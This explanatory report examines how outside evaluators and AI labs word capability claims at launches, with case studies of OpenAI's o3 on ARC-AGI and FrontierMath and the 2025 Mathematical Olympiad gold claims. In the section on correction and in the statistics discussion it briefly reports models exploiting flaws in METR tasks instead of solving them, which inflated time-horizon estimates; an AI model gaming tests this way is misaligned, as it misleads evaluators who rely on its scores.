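# How third-party evaluators should word capability milestone claims at joint announcements with AI labs

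## What outside evaluators do at an AI launch

AI labs, the companies that develop AI models, publish test results when they release a new model. Some of those results come from third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the lab that test the model or review the lab's evidence about it. The lab and the evaluator often publish on the same day, sometimes on the same page. The statement that draws the most attention is usually a capability milestone claim, a claim that the model has reached a named level such as a record score, human parity or a gold medal.

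ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Both scores come from the same set of puzzles, but with different versions of the software around the model. The opening of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher score. Both numbers are correct, but how readers interpret them depends on the wording. Different people settle different parts of that wording in the weeks before a launch.

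### Who the evaluators are, and why labs want them

Benchmark makers write fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule so that people can compare models. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, maintains the ARC-AGI puzzles. According to the foundation, labs including OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported ARC-AGI scores in 2025. The foundation tests commercial models on a semi-private set of tasks, which the public never sees but which pass through the lab's servers during the test. It requires labs to keep none of that data but concedes that some may leak over time. In November 2025, the foundation announced that five labs had sponsored the third ARC-AGI benchmark, but its policy gives sponsors no say over what it tests or when it publishes.

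Risk assessors want to know whether a model could do serious damage, either by acting on its own or by being used by someone malicious. The assessor that comes up most often in this report is METR, a nonprofit. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. Twelve of the fifteen evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* are labeled "Partnership". The three that METR did without company involvement all concern Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen.

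Governments have their own institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes the job as verifying companies' claims and rules out certifying a model as safe, because the science is too young. An international network of ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, now shares methods. State backing does not guarantee access before release. In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, withheld its newest model from the British institute until after release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

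Competition juries differ from other outside evaluators because their job is to rank people. The coordinators of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, mark answers against a scheme they wrote for those students. A lab that enters a model, or says how the model would have placed, benefits from the medal's prestige.

A lab could do nearly all of this testing alone. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "self-confirmation" and public trust among the reasons for inviting outsiders, and *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, adds expertise that a lab may lack. A score is also more useful for marketing when someone outside the lab vouches for it. On the Astra launch page, a comment from ARC Prize's president appears alongside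 endorsements from customers such as the trading firm Jane Street. The evaluator gains access to unreleased models, models without their safeguards, and sometimes a model's raw written reasoning.

### From access to correction

The process usually starts with a contract. OpenAI's published sample terms treat an unreleased model's outputs, and the evaluator's own findings from it, as OpenAI's confidential information. The evaluator must submit any publication for written approval, so the power to block publication is settled before testing begins. Results from the generally released version are exempt from the confidentiality terms when they appear in non-commercial research. Few people at the evaluator know about the work. METR (2026), for example, restricts information on unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

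Access also determines which versions of a model the evaluator can describe. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (saved states of a model still in development) as well as the final launch candidates. A score from an early checkpoint describes a version that customers may never use.

The evaluator then tests the model, working to a deadline that the lab sets. The British institute planned three tiers of testing. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Standard tests would include manual work and take one to two weeks. The deepest assessments would use full expert attack teams and take several weeks. The evaluator normally chooses the measure, and NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the government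 institutes' network, recommends defining it precisely in advance because the definition limits what anyone can later claim from the result.

The lab has more influence over the test conditions, above all the harness, which is the software that controls a model's tools, memory and handling of long sessions during a test. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) asks evaluators of the company's models to run at least a baseline through Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. The request is reasonable, since a bare harness can hide abilities that users will find within a day, but it means that the lab, which has the most to gain from the result, helps set up the test.

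Early estimates can change substantially during review. METR first estimated the time horizon of an earlier model, GPT-5.4, at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited flaws in some tasks instead of solving them, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes. An evaluator who shares the first figure with a lab's communications team may have trouble retracting it.

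Next, the evaluator sends the lab a draft to check for confidential information. OpenAI says it also checks for factual accuracy, but the line between fact and interpretation is not always obvious. For example, calling a harness "the standard harness" could be either. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would look only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. Sato, a METR staff member, has listed what one such review removed, including some longer extracts of a model's reasoning, and also reports that the review did not affect conclusions or tone.

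The lab should also send the evaluator a draft of its own summary of the evaluator's work, which it writes for the launch page and for the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. OpenAI's sample terms contain no matching right for the evaluator to approve that summary. The terms are excerpts, so a full contract may include one, but an evaluator should not assume it does.

Before a large launch, the lab's communications staff often brief selected journalists under embargo, an agreement to hold the information until a set time. The headline number is chosen at this stage, usually by the lab. Reporters write their stories from the briefing, perhaps with a line from the evaluator, and finish them before the evaluator's full page goes up. Unlike a press embargo, which only sets a common publication time, an embargo on the evaluator's results could suppress them, so ARC Prize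 bars sponsors from imposing one and commits to publishing within 30 days of a model's public release.

On launch day, the lab's page, the system card, the evaluator's post and the news stories appear at about the same time, and they may not agree. How quickly an error is corrected depends on how quickly someone notices it. Under its policy, ARC Prize can remove a result from its leaderboard and announce the removal. News outlets have to catch their own errors. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* told readers that the site's launch coverage had compared scores from two different harnesses without a warning.

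### The six parts of a claim

Suppose a lab releases a model called Lark 2 and announces that it "matches professional bookkeepers". An outside evaluator ran the test. The claim has six parts when written out in full.

| Part | Lark 2 |
| --- | --- |
| Which model version | The release candidate of 3 May; the version on sale since 20 May has extra safeguards |
| Under what conditions | Highest reasoning setting, the lab's own harness, one attempt per task, at most $20 of computing per task |
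| On what measure | Share of 250 hidden bookkeeping tasks solved: 210, or 84% |
| Compared with what | The median of 40 paid bookkeepers, who had two hours per task: 80% |
| With what uncertainty | 95% confidence interval of about 79.5% to 88.5% |
| What the evaluator infers | On short, self-contained tasks of this kind, the model does about as well as a typical bookkeeper |

The interval comes from the usual formula for a proportion, 1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 250), or about 4.5 percentage points either way. The bookkeepers' 80% lies inside it, so the evaluator can defend "matches" but not "beats". The formula accounts only for chance in the selection of the 250 tasks, not for variation between runs, uncertainty in the human figure, or any cheating by the model.

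Changing one part changes the headline. With a minimal harness, Lark 2 might solve 160 of the 250 tasks, or 64%, and fall well short of the bookkeepers. If the best of the 40 bookkeepers solved 93%, the model matches a typical professional but scores below a good one. The step from measure to inference is the easiest to overlook. Bookkeepers also spend time chasing clients for missing receipts, and none of the tasks involves a client.

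The OpenAI playbook says reports should state the claim under test, the exact system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the system's abilities and the checks on validity. It cites a British test of hacking skills in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, so a claim based on such a result should describe it as a lower bound on the system's ability.

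OpenAI's list has no separate entry for statistical uncertainty, which is strange given how large that uncertainty can be. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted the model's cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. METR called none of its figures robust. It said it based its inference that the model would not enable fully automated AI research largely on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. ARC Prize uses a single run, so its scores include no estimate of how much a second run would differ.

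### What "evaluated by" can mean

An evaluator's name on a launch page can stand for four quite different amounts of work.

The evaluator may have run the test itself, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. It then knows the test conditions firsthand and can vouch for the score, though not for how the model behaves outside the test.

An outside evaluator may have checked the lab's own run. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions to be as dangerous as possible and measured the result. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that, so assessors spent several weeks examining records of the runs and recommending changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. They can say that the method looked sound and the records fit the conclusion. "Independently tested" would be wrong, because OpenAI took the measurements.

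An outside evaluator may review the lab's argument. METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report about the danger of catastrophe from models that automate AI research. Such a reviewer judges whether the evidence, much of which comes from the lab, supports the conclusion. The text under review can also change, and METR promised a further review if the public version differed in ways that affected its opinion.

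Sometimes the evaluator only supplies the benchmark. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI ran ARC Prize's puzzles on its own model in its own harness. In such cases, the benchmark maker is responsible only for the quality of the puzzles. Readers who see the benchmark's name next to a score will often assume that its maker confirmed the score. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by licensing a "Verified" badge for use only beside scores that it has confirmed.

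### The comparison with clinical trials

Medicine has been announcing results from work shared by companies and outside experts for much longer than AI has. A sponsor, often a drug company, runs and pays for a trial. Investigators, mostly doctors at hospitals and clinics, enrol and treat the patients. In many large trials, a data and safety monitoring board of independent experts reviews the accumulating data, which the sponsor does not see, and advises whether to continue. The sponsor then announces the headline outcome, called the topline result, often in a press release weeks or months before the full data appear in a journal.

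An AI launch is publicized much like a clinical trial result. The party with money at stake writes the first headline, outsiders bound by confidentiality know more than the public does, and the details come out after people have formed opinions. An evaluator that runs its own test resembles a trial investigator. One that privately reviews the lab's evidence is a little like a trial's data monitoring board but, unlike the board, gets no early access to data that the sponsor cannot see.

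AI launch announcements are subject to fewer outside checks than drug trial announcements. A drug trial's sponsor normally names the primary endpoint, the outcome that will decide success, in a public registry before the results are in. Anyone can later check whether the press release reports that outcome or a more flattering one. Most AI launches have no such registration, so a lab can run dozens of benchmarks and lead with its best results. OpenAI notes on the Astra page that each score is the maximum across reasoning settings, which is roughly like a drug company reporting whichever dose worked best on each symptom. A drug regulator can also demand the underlying data and refuse approval. Few AI models face anything comparable before release, and METR warns readers not to treat its own evaluation as formal oversight.

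An AI evaluation can be easier to repeat than a large drug trial, which takes years and thousands of patients. Anyone with an account and a budget can repeat an evaluation of a released model the same afternoon, if the evaluator has said which version it tested and how.

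## OpenAI's o3 launch, December 2024: ARC Prize on stage and Epoch AI's undisclosed funding

OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in a livestream on 20 December 2024. It had not released the model, so the public could not repeat the evaluations it announced. ARC Prize's president came on stage to announce one of the scores, from a test ARC Prize had run itself. ARC Prize published most of the awkward details the same day, though not on stage. OpenAI announced another score, on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the nonprofit research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had run that test itself, and the public did not learn until a month later that OpenAI also owned the questions.

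### The livestream

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began by telling viewers that they could not use o3 yet. Mark Chen, who led research, presented its scores in programming, mathematics and science and said that models were close to saturating several of these tests. He recommended harder benchmarks instead, including FrontierMath. He said that everything else on the market scored under 2% on FrontierMath, while o3 scored over 25% in "aggressive" settings. Then he invited up Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize.

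Kamradt's benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, was published in 2019 by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle has a few pairs of colored grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. According to Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, a machine transcript of the event, Kamradt explained that every puzzle needs a different skill, so a model cannot rely on memorization. He also told the audience that any system that beat the benchmark would be an important milestone towards general intelligence.

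o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, he announced. ARC Prize had verified the score, and the run was within the computing limit for its public leaderboard. "As a capabilities demonstration", with much more computing, the model had reached 87.5%. Kamradt compared this with human performance, which he put at an "85% threshold", and called passing it a major milestone. He finished by saying that he looked forward to partnering with OpenAI on ARC Prize's next benchmark.

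One of the OpenAI hosts replied that ARC-AGI was a benchmark "we've been targeting". Altman then seems to have said that OpenAI had done no specific work for it, though the transcript is garbled there. Nobody on stage mentioned what o3 had trained on, what the runs had cost or who had paid for FrontierMath.

The programmer Simon Willison (2024) described the slide in *Live blog*. It plotted score against computing per task. Five red dots showed OpenAI's earlier o1 models scoring from 8% to 32%, and two blue dots, labeled "low" and "high", showed o3 at 75.7% and 87.5%. A minute later, Willison wrote that, according to Kamradt, a model had beaten the top human result for the first time.

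Kamradt had not said that. The 85% was an estimate of average human performance, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained the next day in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). It came from parts of the training set, whose puzzles are meant to be easier than the test puzzles. Entrants also needed 85% to win ARC Prize's $600,000 grand prize. Kamradt's phrase conflated the prize threshold with the human average, and within a minute a specialist blogger typing in real time had taken it to mean a human record. A general audience probably heard it the same way.

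His choice of comparison also made the jump look steeper. Kamradt said that leading models had taken five years to go from 0% to 5%. That was true of the GPT series, but the slide already showed an o1 model at 32%. Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, put o1 Pro at about 50% in a list that Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reproduced. The rise from that score to o3's 76% is much smaller than the rise from 5%. Entrants in ARC Prize's own competition, who build programs specially for these puzzles, had reached about 55% on a separate private set, but under different rules, so their scores are not strictly comparable with o3's.

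### What ARC Prize put in writing

ARC Prize published its full report, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), on the day of the event. It covers four runs:

| Test set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens | Cost as now listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 |
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 |
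| Public, 400 tasks | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $66,772 |
| Public, 400 tasks | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 |

As Mitchell understood the method, o3 made six or 1,024 independent attempts (samples) at each puzzle and submitted the most common answer. ARC Prize estimated that the larger run used 172 times as much computing as the smaller one. It scored 11.8 percentage points higher on the semi-private set. Mitchell also thought that 100 tasks were too few for strong conclusions.

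ARC Prize was frank that it tested at these two levels "at OpenAI's direction", but it gave no reason for the choice. The two runs are so far apart that a reader can't tell whether o3 needed 50 samples or 900 to pass 85%, a difference of several hundred thousand dollars at the prices now listed. The labels are also easy to misread, because ARC Prize's table sorts the runs by efficiency, so the 75.7% run is "high" in the table and "low" on the slide.

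The 87.5% run also exceeded the leaderboard's $10,000 limit. Kamradt hinted at this with the phrase "capabilities demonstration". ARC Prize said it more plainly in its launch-day post, which called that configuration "not eligible", as Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *o3, Oh My* recorded.

ARC Prize at first withheld the cost of the 1,024-sample runs because OpenAI had not set a price. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison estimated it at $1,148,444 by multiplying the $6,677 that ARC Prize had listed for the six-sample run on the public set by 172. His estimate was probably about twice too high, since the 1,024-sample run on that set used only about 86 times as many tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize repriced the runs at the rate for o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Knoop called this rate a proxy in a TechCrunch article that survives as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s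 o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the rate for o3-pro, $80 per million tokens.

The last update seems to have missed one cell in the table. It lists $66,772 for the six-sample run on the public set, ten times the launch figure, but at $80 per million tokens that run would cost about $8,900. The leftover figure implies a March rate of about $600 per million tokens. At that rate, the 87.5% run cost roughly $3.4 million, and the 75.7% run would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit for first place on the leaderboard.

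ARC Prize acted honestly. It had to estimate a price for a product that did not have one, and it dated each change. But the dollar figures changed by a factor of ten while the token counts did not change. An evaluator in the same position could report token and sample counts first, and give the cost as a dated estimate.

### Training on the training set

ARC Prize labeled the model "tuned" in its report and explained in a note that OpenAI said it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set (300 of 400 puzzles) but had given no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it did not know how much of the score came from it.

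Many readers reacted badly to this. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, wrote that it raised serious questions about the announcement. Garg, an OpenAI researcher, replied that the puzzles were a "tiny fraction" of o3's general training and that OpenAI had done no extra training on such puzzles for the final version. Asked whether the team had been thinking about ARC when it trained o3, Garg said no. That is hard to reconcile with "we've been targeting", although a company can track its progress on a test without designing a model for that test.

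OpenAI was entitled to train o3 on the training puzzles, since Chollet wrote them for that purpose and the test puzzles are different. Mowshowitz pointed out that earlier leaders had trained on far more purpose-made data. Mitchell's objection is better. She had been attracted to the benchmark because a solver should need little or no training on it, and Kamradt had just described it to the livestream audience in much the same terms. A tuned model's score is still a real result, but it is weaker evidence of learning on the spot. Knoop marked only the two o3 scores "tuned" in his list, while the slide showed the o3 and o1 models on one graph with no such mark.

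### "Genuine breakthrough" and "I don't think o3 is AGI yet"

Chollet, who wrote the report, called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" and "a qualitative shift in AI capabilities". He wrote that all intuition about AI would need updating. Later in the report, he denied that o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every area.

Chollet supported the denial by noting that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He also made a testable prediction that it might score under 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2, where a smart person would get over 95%. He wrote that o3 was "arguably approaching" human level on ARC puzzles, which is more cautious than Kamradt's description of the score as a milestone above the human threshold.

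But OpenAI had not claimed that o3 was AGI, and denying it did not help readers judge the claims that ARC Prize did make, which depended on the tuning, the cost and the human baseline. The results supported a sentence such as "o3 scored far higher than any general-purpose model we have tested". To call the result a qualitative shift in what AI can do, ARC Prize needed some idea of how an untuned o3 would have scored, and it had said that it had none. Reasoning models have improved so much since then that Chollet's instinct looks right, but the evidence in December 2024 did not support wording as strong as his.

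Chollet left one caveat out of his report's conclusion. He had proposed that o3 works by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, but warned that "we can only speculate" about the specifics. Mitchell noted that Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought the idea misguided. In the conclusion, however, Chollet states as fact that o3 works by program search. Readers who skip to the conclusion, as journalists on deadline often do, will miss the warning.

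OpenAI researcher Noam Brown thought people were reading too much into the ARC result, though he added that Chollet and Knoop had always been clear that beating the benchmark would not mean AGI. They had been clear about this in writing, but on stage Kamradt described the benchmark as a milestone towards general intelligence and then announced a score above what he called the human threshold, without that disclaimer.

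### The o3 that customers got

The o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested. An OpenAI host had told the December audience that the company was still training o3 for safety, but the changes went further. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI had confirmed that the released o3 could take images, had less computing power available for each answer, and had been trained further for chat and other products. OpenAI also said that it had not trained this version directly on ARC puzzles, though some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are public. In a separate statement quoted in *Nobody's Perfect*, ARC Prize added that every version on sale was smaller than the one it had tested.

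The model that scored 87.5% was not for sale when OpenAI released o3 four months later. The released model scored 41% on the semi-private set at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. It scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

These numbers don't isolate the cause of the drop, because the model, the computing and the ARC training all changed between December and April. "Low" in December meant six pooled attempts, while in April it was a setting for how long the model reasons. The 53% does suggest that practice on the training puzzles didn't fully explain the December score, since a model without that direct practice still did far better than o1's 32%.

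ARC Prize handled the high setting well. The model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize could have published 82% as the score, or about 30% if it counted the missing answers as wrong. It ranked neither number, because the model had tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first. It disclosed the partial figures and warned against reporting them.

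In December, ARC Prize wrote that o3 had trained on 75% of the *public training set*. In April, it less carefully wrote "75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which, read literally, would include test puzzles.

ARC Prize also added a notice to the top of its old report saying that the model OpenAI had released was not the one it had tested. It labeled the December version a preview on its leaderboard. An evaluator testing an unreleased model could add that label on the first day, while people are still reading. ARC Prize now reports cost alongside every score.

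### FrontierMath

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced Epoch's benchmark on 8 November 2024 as a set of hundreds of original problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that no model could have been trained on them, and the best models solved about 2%.

Epoch did not mention OpenAI because its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked for permission before the November announcement and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, received it only shortly before the o3 launch. For six weeks, mathematicians and journalists discussed FrontierMath as an independent test while OpenAI, which had paid for it, prepared to announce a record on it.

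On 20 December OpenAI published a chart showing o3 at 25.2% on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. Chen called it "Epoch AI's" benchmark and stressed that the problems were new and unpublished. McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, posted that FrontierMath and ARC were test sets "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated". Neither Chen nor McAleese mentioned that OpenAI had a copy of FrontierMath.

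Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, vouched publicly and in technical detail for a score that Epoch had not checked and that its client, OpenAI, had produced. He posted that he was "genuinely impressed" by the 25.2%, which he described as the share of problems o3 had solved on its first attempt. Chen had spoken only of aggressive settings, and OpenAI's chart also contained an unexplained lower figure, under 10%, which some readers took to be the single-attempt score. Epoch staff later conceded they did not know what the higher figure measured. A day after the launch, Besiroglu announced a harder set of problems, and it emerged in January that OpenAI had commissioned this work too.

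Epoch disclosed its partnership with OpenAI on launch day and added a line to the fifth version of its paper: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes this line as a footnote.

Many of the mathematicians still didn't know about the funding. In January 2025 a contractor on the project complained on the forum LessWrong, and Besiroglu apologized there. He wrote that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions and had agreed verbally not to train on them. He said that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open, particularly with the contributors. Marcus told Fortune that the presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*).

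Within days, Epoch explained in a formal statement that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch could test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions. The contract had always allowed Epoch to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying, as long as it did not name the company, but Epoch admitted that it had failed to do so systematically.

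Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath. McAleese later denied that the company had used the problems to guide the model's development at all, and Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was legitimate. But a lab that promises not to train on the problems could still run them privately, as often as it likes, to choose between versions of a model, and outsiders cannot inspect a verbal agreement. Glazer said that Epoch could not vouch for the 25% until it had run its own test.

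For that test, Epoch planned a hold-out set of problems to be kept from the lab, but its descriptions of the set were inconsistent. Besiroglu wrote as though the set already existed and OpenAI had not seen it. Glazer wrote that Epoch was still developing it and promised an "airtight" test in which OpenAI would have no prior exposure to the problems, as Montti reported in Search Engine Journal. Epoch then disclosed in its formal statement that OpenAI would receive the 50 problems, though not their solutions.

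In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that this was not a hold-out, since OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems. He added that rival labs would not get the same advance look. Epoch could fairly answer that any test run through a lab's servers exposes the questions, but that exposure comes after the first result, and OpenAI's would come before. Withholding the solutions makes cheating more expensive and harder to pass off as an accident, but it does not justify a claim of "zero prior exposure", because OpenAI would still have the questions in advance.

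Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3. He was only partly right, since Epoch tested the released o3 and published the results on 18 April 2025, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported. The model solved about 10% of the problems, slightly fewer than the smaller o3-mini at its high setting. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power in December. OpenAI had also used a set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said that the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The gap doesn't prove that the 25.2% was false, but no outsider has confirmed it, and nobody could do so with the released model.

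### Was a footnote enough?

ARC Prize and Epoch both made disclosures off stage on launch day, but they differed in how much a diligent reader could find out.

| Fact | On stage | First disclosed in writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 87.5% run exceeded the leaderboard's limit | Hinted at | ARC Prize, same day |
| o3 had trained on ARC puzzles | No | ARC Prize, same day |
| OpenAI chose the two levels of computing | No | ARC Prize, same day |
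| OpenAI had supported FrontierMath | No | Epoch, same day |
| OpenAI had access to problems and solutions | No | Besiroglu, January 2025 |
| OpenAI owned the problems | No | Epoch, January 2025 |

Anyone who read ARC Prize's report on 20 December had enough information to discount the score sensibly. The report was the natural place to look, and it disclosed the tuning in its opening lines as well as in the note. But ARC Prize failed the people who only watched the announcement. In perhaps ten more seconds, Kamradt could have told them that o3 had been tuned on the public puzzles and that the larger run exceeded the cost limit.

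Epoch's acknowledgment was not enough, and better placement would have helped only a little. "Support in creating the benchmark" could mean free computing, advice or a small grant. To judge the 25.2%, readers needed to know that the company with the record score owned the questions and could read most of the answers, which the acknowledgment did not disclose. Few people would have looked for it in the fifth version of a paper they had read in November. A sufficient disclosure would have fitted under OpenAI's chart: "OpenAI paid for this benchmark, has access to most of the problems and solutions, and ran this test itself."

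The Decoder argued, fairly, that the secrecy did not undermine the quality of the benchmark, since the source of funding does not change how hard the problems are. But the secrecy did harm the mathematicians, some of whom might have declined the work had they known, and Epoch's credibility as an independent evaluator. Epoch could have avoided most of this harm in the summer or autumn of 2024 by refusing a contract that let OpenAI decide when the public learned of its role.

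Epoch AI has changed its disclosure practice a good deal. Its *Funders* page lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including an OpenAI-funded audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, and commits Epoch to disclosing any sponsorship or data access it agrees with industry. The benchmark's own page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to part of it. It also announces a June 2026 correction of errors in 42% of the problems, gives a count of what changed and links to the old version. Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath scores, now mentions the OpenAI funding in its description of the data.

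## The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad: an embargo and two gold-medal claims

Seven months after the o3 launch, OpenAI announced another mathematics result that the test's owner had not checked. On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, posted that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that month's International Mathematical Olympiad. On 21 July Google DeepMind announced that its model had solved the same five. Each company reported 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators had marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI had recruited three former medallists to mark its model's proofs.

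### Two papers with the same score

Contestants sit two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each, and a complete proof earns seven points. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), 26 of the 630 students outscored the models, and five of those students got full marks. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) put the number of gold medals at 67, so 41 students must have tied with the models at 35 points.

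Wei said that OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The three graders worked independently and then agreed on every score. Wei posted the proofs but did not name the graders. Google's model was a version of Gemini Deep Think. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) disclosed that Google had given it extra training in theorem proving, a curated collection of good solutions, and general hints on olympiad problems.

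OpenAI's choice of graders had a precedent. Scientific American reported that Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both mathematicians and former gold medallists, marked the work of Google's systems in 2024, when the systems scored 28 points, one short of gold.

But if a stricter marker had taken one point off any of the five proofs by OpenAI's model, the score would have earned a silver. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that OpenAI's graders had not used the official marking schemes, which are confidential, according to Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*. The proofs were also hard to read because they were written like notes, and one forum reader complained that the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. Epoch AI, in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), found no logical gap in either company's five solutions, so OpenAI's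 score of 35 is probably right.

### Who asked OpenAI to wait

Jiang's forum thread *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025) preserves some of the posts in which Noam Brown, who worked on the model with Wei, gave OpenAI's account. About two months earlier, Brown wrote, the olympiad had emailed OpenAI about a version of the contest in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language, and nobody offered it that option. Before announcing, Brown spoke to one member of the olympiad's board, who asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, and OpenAI agreed.

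Other companies had arranged for the olympiad to assess their models. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, reported that the organisers met them on 16 July and that everyone there agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. (Jackson's article describes Samin as OpenAI's former chief technology officer, which is wrong.)

Myers, who had co-marked Google's 2024 entry, gave the coordinators' view in Jiang's thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025) on the day of OpenAI's post. He had permission from the olympiad's secretary general to report a general sense among the jury and coordinators that such early announcements were "rude and inappropriate". The coordinators wanted companies to wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. Myers said he could not speak for the board. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the board had asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts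 had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim, but he gave no date.

These accounts conflict less than the online argument suggested. One board member could have made a mild request to Brown while the cooperating companies followed a stricter agreement that Brown had never heard of. It remains unclear whether the board's request to "all AI labs" reached OpenAI, and neither side quoted a written version. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* states that no formal agreement governed AI participation.

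One accusation, made in a second-hand report in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, is that OpenAI announced its result before the closing ceremony. This looks false. A volunteer grader with no sympathy for the companies wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that an AI company, evidently OpenAI, had posted within an hour after the students received their medals. That supports Brown, although an hour is a short wait.

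OpenAI seems to have complied with the only request it says it received. It could also have asked what the other labs had agreed to. Three weeks earlier, Myers had publicly written that developers who wanted independent marking should already have been talking to the organisers. He had also warned that companies in a hurry might announce results while the people best placed to comment were still at the olympiad or flying home.

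### What the president certified

The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, made two statements about AI results. The earlier one appears in the olympiad's closing-day statement of 19 July, which a contributor copied into Jiang's thread. Dolinar said that the olympiad "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing, any human involvement, and whether the results could be reproduced. He would say only that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI model produced it. This is nearly a tautology, and it did not confirm any company's score.

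Two days later, Dolinar confirmed in Google's post that Google DeepMind had earned 35 points, "a gold medal score", and praised the clarity of the proofs. His statement certified the answers, but the limits from 19 July still applied, because a marker can't see from a finished proof how the model produced it.

| Question | Google's result | OpenAI's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are the five proofs complete and worth 35 points? | The olympiad confirmed it | OpenAI's three graders agreed |
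| Did the model keep to the time limit? | Google's word | OpenAI's word |
| Did it work without human help? | Google's word | OpenAI's word |
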